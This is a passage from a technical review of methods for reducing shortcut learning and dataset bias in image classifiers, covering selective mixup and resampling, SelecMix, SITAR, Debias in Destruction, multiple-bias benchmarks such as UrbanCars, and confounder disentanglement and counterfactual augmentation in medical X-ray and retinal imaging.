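SelecMix's auxiliary network was also less accurate on faces. With a linear classifier added, it identified the biased feature 95.5% of the time on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, but only 59.1% of the time on BFFHQ. SelecMix still reached 71.6% on BFFHQ, not far below the 75.0% it reached when the researchers supplied the true genders. Recognising the most extreme pairs may be enough, or part of the gain may not depend on recognising gender.

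### How choosing pairs changes the training data

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) examined methods that blend chosen pairs of examples in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*. Damien Teney also co-wrote SelecMix. They pointed out that choosing pairs changes how often each kind of example appears in training, whether or not the pairs are blended.

Suppose that 78% of examples belong to class A and 22% to class B, and that each example gets a partner from the other class. The partners are 22% A and 78% B, so the two halves together are exactly balanced. With C classes, let pᵢ be the share of class i. If each partner's class is equally likely to be any of the others, class i makes up (1 − pᵢ)/(C − 1) of the partners. In the combined data, the gap between a class's share and an equal share of 1/C shrinks by the factor

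(C − 2) / (2(C − 1))

This is 0 for two classes, 0.44 for ten, and always below one half, so the classes always become more balanced. Teney and colleagues prove this in terms of entropy.

Pairing can also weaken a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Consider a rule that pairs each image with one that has the same background but the other type of bird, like the second type of contradicting pair in SelecMix:

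| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| Their partners | 1% | 22% | 73% | 4% |
| Both together | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% |

The background no longer predicts the bird, although nothing has been blended or disentangled. The proportions Teney and colleagues measured in training were within about a percentage point of those in the last row.

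To isolate this effect, they chose pairs as usual but put the images into the batch unblended, then dropped half at random to keep the batch the same size. Any change from standard training must then come from resampling. They tried this on five datasets where selective mixup had previously improved results:

| Dataset | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | The best selective mixup was no better than the best plain resampling |
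| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | The best pairing rule worked better without blending, and nothing beat sampling all combinations of label and topic equally |
| Yearbook | Gender in school portraits from different years | Blending pairs from the same class gave a gain that resampling cannot explain; adding class resampling gave the best result |
| Preprint titles | Subject, from 172 categories | Blending and resampling both helped, and their effects added up |
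| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | Blending and resampling both helped, but blending added almost nothing in the best combination |

Resampling helps when the test data are more balanced than the training data. In MIMIC-Readmission, the larger class made up 78.2% of the training data but 66.5% of the test data. The best methods sampled it 64.3% of the time, which is closer to its share of the test data than either the original proportion or an even split.

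Teney and colleagues then reversed the Yearbook dataset, training on portraits from 1970 to 2010 and testing on those from 1930 to 1970, so that the test data were less balanced than the training data. Methods that had improved accuracy in the original direction now reduced it. They conclude that many published improvements depend on an accidental property of the benchmarks.

The 2023 version states that resampling explains "much of the improvements" in earlier work. In the conference version, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) changed this to "some of the improvements" and described the effects of mixing and resampling as additive and largely independent. The weaker wording fits the results better because blending clearly helped on some datasets.

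### Whether resampling explains SelecMix

Both versions used the basic form of LISA, a method from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) that needs recorded domains or bias labels, and neither tested SelecMix. The 2023 version suggests that resampling "likely plays a role" in SelecMix and similar methods, while the 2024 version describes the interaction as unknown.

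Some of SelecMix's results fit the resampling explanation. Random mixup did little for accuracy on the benchmarks and often lowered it, so the gains depend on which pairs are mixed. Hwang and colleagues also compared SelecMix with LISA, giving both the true bias labels. SelecMix scored 70.6% against 60.9% on Colored MNIST at 0.5%, and 75.0% against 65.2% on BFFHQ. Unlike LISA, SelecMix always gives the selected image more weight in the mix and keeps its label, which increases the influence of bias-conflicting images.

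But plain oversampling does not seem to be enough. In the experiment on variety described earlier, Lee and colleagues used the true bias labels to fill half of every batch with bias-conflicting images. These are the results for datasets with 1% bias-conflicting images:

| Training | Bias labels used | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Lee and colleagues) | No | 49.9% | 24.0% |
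| Oversampling (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| DFA (Lee and colleagues) | No | 81.7% | 36.5% |
| Standard (Hwang and colleagues) | No | 50.5% | 26.1% |
| SelecMix (Hwang and colleagues) | No | 83.6% | 41.9% |

Oversampling raised accuracy by 17 points on Colored MNIST and 9 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. SelecMix raised it by 33 and 16 points over standard training, so oversampling would account for a little over half of each gain. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different papers and oversampling to a share other than one half might have worked better.

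SelecMix also beat Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified. JTT reached 62.4% on Colored MNIST and 28.6% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, and 58.4% on BFFHQ. JTT has to infer which examples are bias-conflicting, so errors in that step could explain part of its lower accuracy.

Swapping and blending therefore both seem to add something beyond resampling, probably variety. Blending can add it without a disentangled representation, and did so more effectively than swapping on these benchmarks. Blending's contribution could be tested directly by training on SelecMix's selected images without blending them, as Teney and colleagues did for LISA.

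More recent work has done little to settle this question. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) repeats the finding that resampling often performs nearly as well as mixup-based methods. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) applies selective mixup to tests that choose each question based on earlier answers. It blends records with the same label and credits this with making bias-conflicting data more diverse.

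### Using a split without swapping

A disentangled representation can also help without any swapping. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, present SITAR, which makes a classifier less sensitive to the parts of a code that look like shortcuts. The code comes from a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty to encourage separate factors. For each number zⱼ in the code, SITAR calculates the strength of its correlation with the label, vⱼ, and treats a high value as a sign of a shortcut. It then adds noise during training:

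z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α·vⱼ·eⱼ

Here eⱼ is standard Gaussian noise and α sets its overall strength. The classifier has to predict the right label from the noisy code, and another term penalizes differences between its outputs for the clean and noisy codes.

A linear classifier with output w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ shows the effect. The noise changes the output by α(v₁w₁e₁ + v₂w₂e₂), and the average square of this change is

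α²(v₁²w₁² + v₂²w₂²)

If colour has v₁ = 0.72 and one aspect of shape has v₂ = 0.1, relying on colour is penalised about 52 times as heavily as relying equally on that aspect of shape. For nonlinear classifiers, Pal and colleagues prove that weak noise acts approximately like a penalty proportional to vⱼ² in each dimension, applied to the slope of the output and to a term that depends on the output's curvature. Penalising the slope is a form of Jacobian regularisation (the Jacobian is the table of all such slopes).

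They tested SITAR on the two-class coloured digits, where relying on shape gives at most about 75%. The table gives accuracy on test data in which colour usually points to the wrong label:

| Training images whose colour matches the label | Standard training | JTT | LfF | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 56.3% | 58.5% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
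| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

At 90%, LfF did almost as well as SITAR, even though LfF does not use a disentangled code. At 100%, there were no bias-conflicting images to resample or reweight, and only SITAR still worked. SITAR needed both a code that separated colour from shape and noise targeted at specific dimensions. Accuracy fell to about 10% when the β-VAE's penalty was too weak to separate colour from shape, and adding equal noise to every dimension did not help.

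SITAR's success at 100% depends entirely on the assumption that the features most strongly correlated with the label are shortcuts. In both of Lin and colleagues' digit datasets, colour predicts the label better than shape does. SITAR would therefore probably suppress colour in both, which would help on CMNIST and hurt on MCOLOR.

Pal and colleagues also removed every bias-conflicting image from the training sets of two photographic benchmarks. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and biased feature. When the target was blond hair and the bias was gender, SITAR reached 58.9%, compared with 27.5% for standard training. On Waterbirds it reached only 31.0%, compared with 23.9%. They attribute this result to the difficulty of disentangling a complex background.

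Chroma-VAE, which divides the code into two parts and discards the one meant to hold the shortcut, reached 54.4% on the hair task but only 11.2% on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues found that it lost much of its robustness when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. They explain that the supposedly clean part still contains the shortcut at a reduced scale, and a classifier with adjustable weights can scale it back up.

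When the training data included bias-conflicting images, SITAR had little advantage over JTT's oversampling. Using features from pretrained networks, both reached 81.1% on the worst group for the hair task, and SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds to JTT's 86.7%. SITAR's lead was larger on the action photographs in BAR, where its average accuracy was 71.7% and JTT's was 68.5%. On tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training data, SITAR reached 83.3% and JTT 81.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

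## Why natural data are harder than the benchmarks

In Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, every training image has a biased feature that nearly always predicts the correct label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that biases in natural data are usually weaker and rarer. When they weakened or removed the bias in two of these benchmarks, DFA became much less accurate than standard training.

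### How strong a bias is, and how widespread

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each value of the biased attribute, such as each colour. The bias magnitude of a value a compares the labels in the whole dataset with the labels of the examples that have a:

ρ(a) = KL( P(y), P(y | a) ) = Σ P(y) · ln[ P(y) / P(y | a) ], summed over the labels y

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the labels of examples with a are distributed exactly as in the whole dataset. Bias prevalence is the share of examples with a value whose magnitude exceeds some threshold θ:

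prevalence = Σ P(a), summed over the values a with ρ(a) > θ

Here is an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, half of birds and half of trucks:

| Background | Birds | Trucks | Share of all photographs | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Grass | 225 | 225 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Street | 185 | 265 | 0.45 | 0.016 |

The magnitude for sky is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. With a threshold of 0.1, only sky is biased and the prevalence is 0.10. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 makes street biased too and raises the prevalence to 0.55. If the collection were built like a benchmark, with two equally common backgrounds, one 99% birds and the other 99% trucks, both magnitudes would be 1.61 and the prevalence would be 1.

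At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks. They looked at the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and between race and risk level in COMPAS, which contains a commercial program's estimates of whether offenders will reoffend.

Kuang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. In the invented collection, 90% of the sky pictures show birds, which is 40 points above the overall rate. The other 900 pictures are 54% trucks, only 4 points above the overall rate. A rare feature can be a strong clue to the label only when it is present. Kuang and colleagues prove that if an attribute has two values, both can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the class it goes with. Even then, if one value is very rare, the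 magnitude of the common one is close to zero. Benchmark designers usually choose frequencies that avoid this, but natural data may not have such frequencies.

The evidence that natural biases are rare is limited. COMPAS contains no images, and according to an appendix to the paper, CelebA resembles the benchmarks when the label is heavy make-up and the biased attribute is gender. Both measures also require a record of the biased attribute, so researchers cannot calculate them for a bias they have not noticed.

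### What happens to bias-neutral examples

Kuang and colleagues call an example bias-neutral if it has no biased feature. At the 0.1 threshold, the 900 pictures with grass or street backgrounds are bias-neutral. They are useful for learning what a bird looks like because their backgrounds give little help in predicting the label.

LfF and DFA both train a deliberately biased network (or branch) and give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. On the benchmarks, that network can fit nearly all its training data using the biased feature. But if most examples are neutral, it can reduce its error on them only by learning the target itself. It then classifies them correctly, so the method gives them little weight.

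For example, suppose the debiased network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 on a neutral image. A biased network that had learned only colour would be guessing among ten digits, so it would give the correct one a probability of 0.1, and the image would get a weight of 0.91. If the biased network had also learned shape and gave the correct digit 0.95, the weight would be 0.19. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that existing methods gave neutral examples little weight.

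They then made versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different patterns of bias. The table shows average accuracy on balanced test sets. The paper calls DFA "DisEnt", and the "repaired" columns show results with a modification described below.

| Bias in the training data | Colored MNIST: standard | DFA | DFA, repaired | Corrupted CIFAR-10: standard | DFA | DFA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
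| Strong, in all ten colours or types of damage | 53.4% | 67.4% | 70.5% | 35.4% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Strong, in only one | 89.8% | 72.2% | 89.0% | 65.1% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| Weak, in all ten | 91.7% | 74.9% | 91.4% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 75.2% | 92.2% | 67.9% | 58.5% | 64.6% |

On Colored MNIST, DFA beat standard training by 14 points when the bias was strong and widespread, but trailed it by 17 points when the bias was weak and by 19 when there was none. With weak bias, DFA did worse even on the bias-conflicting digits it was meant to help, classifying 73.9% of them correctly against 91.1% for standard training. LfF, which does no swapping, did even worse than DFA on the unbiased digits (70.2%), so most of the damage probably comes from the example weights rather than the swaps.

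These datasets are synthetic, and they do not match COCO or COMPAS on the paper's measure. In the weak version, half the images of each colour show its paired digit, so all ten colours are biased, although the paper describes this version as having low magnitude and prevalence. By the formula above, each colour has a magnitude of about 0.37, compared with 3.2 in the strong version. The prevalence would therefore be 1 at a threshold of 0.1.

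The version with one biased colour is closer to a rare bias, but its other colours are not quite neutral. Nearly all images of one digit have the biased colour, so an image in any other colour is almost never that digit. If the ten colours are equally common, this gives each other colour a magnitude of about 0.29. Natural biases like those in COCO and COMPAS probably lie between these versions and no bias. DFA did badly at both ends of that range, so it would probably do badly in between.

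Kuang and colleagues also tested three photographic datasets, again with strong biases. They measured accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BAR and average accuracy for NICO, which shows animals in various contexts, such as on grass. For Waterbirds, they measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately.

| Dataset | Standard training | LfF | DFA | DFA, repaired |
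|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 35.3% | 37.7% | 59.1% | 63.0% |
| NICO | 42.6% | 51.7% | 39.7% | 56.3% |
| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 68.0% |

DFA gained 24 points on BAR, so it can work on real photographs. But BAR's photographs were selected so that actions and places would be strongly correlated, which is the kind of bias DFA needs. On the other two datasets, DFA was no better than standard training or slightly worse.

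### Destroying the target

Kuang and colleagues call their repair Debias in Destruction. It changes only the images that the biased network trains on, and the debiased network still trains on intact ones. For most image datasets, they cut each picture into square patches and shuffle them. This destroys the shape of the object but leaves colour and texture largely intact, so the biased network can learn little except the bias. Neutral examples remain difficult for it, so they keep their high weights.

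Where DFA had previously done worse than standard training, this brought it within 2 points on Colored MNIST but left it 2 to 4 points behind on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The type of destruction also mattered. In one test with LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10, patches 8 pixels wide raised accuracy by 9 points. No other patch size raised it by as much as 2 points, nor did shuffling single pixels or covering the centre of the image.

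To destroy the robust feature, someone has to know which feature it is. Kuang and colleagues assumed that shape defines objects, so they shuffled patches. In CelebA, where the label was hair colour, they converted the pictures to grey, and in text they shuffled the words. These choices rely on the kind of outside knowledge that the impossibility proofs show is needed. If someone shuffled patches in MCOLOR, where colour determines the label, the "biased" network would learn the true cause and the debiased one would learn to avoid it.

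For natural data, Kuang and colleagues tested Just Train Twice (JTT) instead of DFA. Compared with standard training, JTT raised accuracy on the worst group from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments, a set of online comments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The repair added 8.5 points on CelebA, 6.4 on CivilComments and 2.7 on MultiNLI, where JTT remained slightly below standard training. These experiments are useful tests of learning from a biased network's mistakes, but they do not involve swapping.

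### Several biases at once

DFA's code has a single biased part, but a photograph can have several biased features. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car typical of either the city or the country, pasted onto an urban or rural background beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The label is the type of car. In the training data, the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other.

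These are the accuracies on test pictures in which one or both features mislead:

| Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| LfF | 85.6% | 78.8% | 34.0% |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| Group DRO, with background labels only | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
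| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

LfF made the network less dependent on the background but more dependent on the object. JTT reduced reliance on one or the other, depending on how long its first network trained. This happened because a standard network learned to use the background before the object, so no single point in training showed both biases clearly. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background on 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were close to 71%.

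Li, Evtimov and colleagues did not test DFA, but DFA finds the biased feature in much the same way as LfF. If DFA's biased part captured only the background, the object would stay in the robust part, and swapping would leave the object's correlation with the label unchanged. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoids this problem by training a separate final classifier for each type of bias, on images altered to weaken that bias, but someone must list the types of bias in advance.

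*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the pattern with a simple additive model. Suppose the robust feature adds 1 to the correct label's score. The background adds 3 when it helps and subtracts 3 when it misleads, and the object adds or subtracts 2 in the same way. The prediction is correct when the total is positive.

| Picture | Total before | Total after removing reliance on background |
|---|---|---|
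| Only object misleads | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both mislead | 1 − 3 − 2 = −4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Before the correction, a helpful background made up for the misleading object. Once the network stops relying on the background, it gets the first kind of picture wrong. The worst total still improves, from −4 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more biases never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. Some biases can stay, as long as the robust feature outweighs all those that remain.

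Experiments on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark fit this model. Removing reliance on the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both biases raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Watermarks can also bias natural data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. This bias is strong but rare, since it concerns only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a test that retrained only the final layer, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with standard training, 26.2 with LfF and 26.4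 with JTT, so neither LfF nor JTT helped.

*MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, but describes how these biases affect one another as unknown. It suggests that a single token, the small unit of text or image that a transformer processes, may contain more than one shortcut. Separating those shortcuts would then require splitting the token's representation.

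### When the biased feature is not learned first

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined which features networks rely on when every feature predicts the label perfectly. The researchers trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation always matched the label, then tested the networks on pictures where these features indicated different labels. Three very different types of network all relied mainly on colour. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and the order was largely the same across networks and random starting points.

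These preferences depend on the features themselves, not on which one a researcher wants the network to use. In BFFHQ, the target is age and the biased feature is gender, which is easier to learn, so the easy-to-learn assumption holds. If the roles were reversed, gender would be the target, and the "biased" network would probably learn it.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found cases where neither feature comes first. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. One function of some of the entries gave the label, and a simpler function of other entries gave the biased feature, which agreed with the label with probability λ. They compared two kinds of function:

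- **Parity** multiplies the entries together. A network typically makes no visible progress on it for a while and then learns it quickly.
- **Staircase** functions depend on the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, which a network can learn one term at a time.

With parity functions, the network learned the biased feature well before the robust one. JTT and a similar method, SPARE, could then identify most of the bias-conflicting examples. With staircase functions, the network learned both features at the same time, and the overlap between the examples these methods selected and the true bias-conflicting ones (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

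The same failure occurred on a set of paired images with harder features. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the common benchmarks favour these methods because the biased features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the robust ones. They consider staircase functions more representative of real data because the learning curves look more like those on real data.

They also calculated how strongly training pushes a two-layer network towards each feature at the very start, in the parity case. The push is proportional to (λ − ½)·S_b for the biased feature and ½·S_r for the robust one, where S_b and S_r are larger for simpler functions. The biased feature therefore gets the stronger push only if

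(2λ − 1)·S_b > S_r

If S_b is twice S_r, λ must exceed 0.75. If λ is only 0.6, S_b must be more than five times S_r. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for its own model. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), the early influence of a biased feature grows in proportion to the strength of its correlation. So if natural biases are weak, even a simple biased feature may not be learned first.

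The training procedure can also change which feature dominates. Li, Gai and Zhang found that, on two-class coloured digits, adding random noise to the images made a network rely more on colour, while training with smaller batches made it rely less on it. Even if the easy-to-learn assumption holds under one set of training conditions, it may therefore fail under another.

### Combinations that are missing from the data

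With several biased features, some combinations may never appear in training. In UrbanCars, both the background and the object conflict with the label in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the training pictures. Alavi trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 8,000 pictures with four added biases: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time, so all four would conflict with it in about six pictures per million. The expected number among the 8,000 is 0.05, so the training set very likely contains none.

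Reweighting cannot help with a combination that has no examples. Accuracy on the worst group was 0% with standard training, 0.2% with JTT and 34.4% with Group DRO, even though JTT and Group DRO had access to group labels. When Alavi trained on copies in which all four biased features were random, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

This is a good argument for augmentation, including swapping, but Alavi had added the biases and so could change them exactly. On the watermarked Waterbirds, exact edits chosen by an automated procedure gave 98.0% accuracy on the worst group, while edits by generative models gave 78.9%. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background to the other type.

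In NICO, a dataset of real photographs, each type of animal appears in seven contexts in the training set, and the test set adds three contexts in which that animal never appeared during training. If dogs never appear on snow but other animals do, swapping features could in principle produce a dog on snow. Yet DFA scored 3 points below standard training before the repair and 14 points above it afterwards. This suggests that the main obstacle was finding the biased feature, not a lack of images to combine. But the published averages include both familiar and unfamiliar contexts, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the unfamiliar ones.

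### Factors that interact

Swapping also assumes that one factor can change while the other stays fixed. This may not hold for faces, because ageing looks different in men and women. For example, a grey beard is a good sign of age, but almost only men have one. If the robust part of a man's code records the grey beard, combining it with the biased part of a woman's code gives a code for a face that rarely exists. A classifier trained on this code learns little about what older women look like.

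A beard reveals gender as well as age, so it cannot belong to a purely robust part. Leaving it out would remove evidence of age along with the gender information. The encoder could instead combine all such signs into a general estimate of age, but it would have to learn how age looks in both sexes. BFFHQ has very few training faces that show this.

DFA's classifiers cannot make up for this. They are linear, so the score for each label is a sum of two separate terms:

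score = w_i·z_i + w_b·z_b

A given change in the robust part z_i has the same effect on the score whatever the biased part z_b contains. If the same wrinkle means different things on a man's face and a woman's, the encoder has to take that into account before producing z_i.

There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. In Alavi's experiment with four biases, the effects of the individual biases almost perfectly predicted accuracy when several were misleading at once (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). But a corner patch looks much the same with or without a border, so this result may not apply to age and gender. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their robust and biased features are completely separate, which might not be true of real data.

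On BFFHQ, the classifier that DFA trained to follow gender identified it no better than chance. Interaction between age and gender could explain this, but so could the scarcity of faces that break the usual correlation between the two. It could also be that gender isn't enough easier than age for the network to learn it first.

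## Medical images in which the confounder is recorded

With DFA, a researcher has to guess which feature is biased from the order in which a network learns features. Hospitals often make this guess unnecessary, because they record each patient's sex, the scanner and the view of an X-ray. Medical papers call such a feature a confounder. A researcher who has these records can train one part of a code to predict the disease and the other to predict the confounder. The records also identify which part represents the confounder, which is impossible to determine from pooled images and disease labels alone. But the network still has to separate the two features when they are strongly correlated in its training data.

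### A split trained on both labels

Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Their encoder turns each image into just four numbers. The first two, z₁, are meant for the target label y₁, and the other two, z₂, for the confounder y₂. A linear classifier predicts each label from its own part, and training minimises

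½[CE(C₁(z₁), y₁) + CE(C₂(z₂), y₂)] + λ·D(z₁, z₂)

The penalty D is meant to measure how dependent the two parts are, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, z₁ could also encode the confounder, since the confounder helps to predict the disease as long as it is correlated with the disease. Müller and Berens tried three versions of D.

Distance correlation compares how far apart every pair of images in a batch is in z₁ and in z₂. If pairs far apart in z₁ tend to be far apart in z₂, then z₁ and z₂ are dependent. The measure is zero only if they are independent, so it detects nonlinear relationships too.

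Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. It is hard to calculate from a sample, so Müller and Berens used MINE, an extra network that estimates it. MINE learns to distinguish genuine pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same image, from shuffled pairs.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distribution of the z₁ codes with that of the z₂ codes, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. The codes can have the same distribution without being independent. If z₁ and z₂ stored identical numbers, for example, the penalty would be close to zero, even though each could be predicted perfectly from the other.

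The adversarial alternative leaves the code unsplit and trains two classifiers on it, one to predict the disease and one to predict the confounder. The confounder classifier learns as usual, but the encoder receives that classifier's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the confounder harder to predict. If this works, the code is robust but has no biased part to swap.

Müller and Berens used three datasets:

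| Dataset | Target | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs | Sex |
| OCT (cross-sections of the retina) | Drusen, which are deposits under the retina | An added filter that removes one band of fine detail |

They selected the training images so that target and confounder matched in 95% of them. Sex is a real attribute of the CheXpert patients, but its correlation with the target is artificial. They defend this high figure by pointing to a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source. They also tried plain resampling, which repeats images with rare combinations of target and confounder. They tested it alone and combined with each of the other methods.

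### Accuracy and leakage

The hardest test reverses the correlation, so that 95% of the images have combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the AUC on this test. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

The table also gives the leakage, measured by predicting each image's confounder from the 30 images with the most similar z₁. The test uses balanced data, so a clean disease code carries no information about the confounder and the ideal result is 50%.

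| Method | Digits: AUC | Digits: leakage | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: leakage | Retina: AUC | Retina: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88% | 80% | 46% | 85% | 74% | 84% |
| Resampling | 97% | 84% | 84% | 67% | 90% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 59% | 64% | 69% | 93% | 76% |
| Adversarial + resampling | 96% | 55% | 72% | 61% | 92% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 64% | 49% | 76% | 88% | 77% |
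| Distance correlation + resampling | 98% | 52% | 85% | 54% | 98% | 55% |
| MINE | 98% | 48% | 85% | 52% | 97% | 53% |
| MINE + resampling | 97% | 52% | 84% | 50% | 97% | 54% |
| MMD | 91% | 72% | 49% | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + resampling | 97% | 98% | 77% | 60% | 93% | 96% |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining resampling with disentanglement works better than resampling alone. The clearest evidence is from the retinal scans, where adding distance correlation raised the AUC from 90% to 98% and almost eliminated the variation between training runs. On the X-rays it raised the AUC by only 1 point, well within the standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The choice of disentanglement method also matters, because adding the adversary to resampling lowered the X-ray AUC from 84% to 72%.

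Distance correlation worked on the X-rays only with resampling. One likely reason is that accurate records of two correlated features cannot be independent, so the penalty conflicts with the correct answer on biased data. The adversary has a similar problem. Resampling removes the conflict by removing the correlation.

MINE did well without resampling, so the conflict does not always prevent good results, perhaps because the classification terms can outweigh the penalty. But MINE took 501 minutes to train on the digits and 52 on the X-rays, while distance correlation with resampling took 3 minutes on each.

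The AUC does not show whether the split has worked. On the digits, resampling reached an AUC of 97%, yet the stroke thickness could still be predicted from z₁ 84% of the time (the leakage). MMD with resampling had the same AUC and a leakage of 98%. In both cases the classifier had learned to ignore information that was still in z₁. That is good enough for classifying images but not for swapping features. Only MINE, with or without resampling, and distance correlation with resampling kept leakage to 55% or less on all three datasets.

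Even these clean codes may be too simple for swapping. With distance correlation and resampling, the two numbers in z₁ lay almost on a line, so z₁ was effectively a single score for the disease. A swapping method needs the robust part to capture how anatomy varies between patients.

The benefits also depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, no method did much better than standard training unless target and confounder matched in more than 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens dealt with only one known confounder at a time.

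### Generated X-rays as extra training data

Image generators can keep far more of the anatomy than a four-number code can. Given an X-ray and its recorded attributes, a generator computes a code for whatever the attributes do not explain. It then regenerates the image with one attribute changed. Researchers call the result a counterfactual, an estimate of how the patient's X-ray would have looked if, for example, their sex had been different. This is similar to feature swapping, except that a recorded label replaces the biased part of the code.

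Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared counterfactuals with fresh samples, which the same generator produces without starting from a real X-ray. They selected CheXpert images so that sex predicted effusion. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had effusion. They trained the generator on these biased data. They then added one synthetic image for every real one, with the proportions reversed, so that the combined data were balanced. They trained an effusion classifier and tested it on images without the added bias.

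They repeated this with some of the labels hidden, and with three rules for what happens to age and lung volume when another attribute changes. The table averages their AUCs over the three rules and bias levels of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95:

| Share of labels available | No added images | Counterfactuals | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.4% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 74.4% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

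Counterfactuals worked slightly better when all the labels were available, and fresh samples worked better when very few were. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that counterfactuals look more realistic because each starts from a real X-ray, while fresh samples are more varied. Variety matters most when there are few labelled originals to edit.

The improvement extended to another hospital's X-rays. With 10% of the labels, a classifier trained on biased CheXpert images reached an AUC of 87.3% on the MIMIC collection, and the best type of counterfactual raised this to 89.7%.

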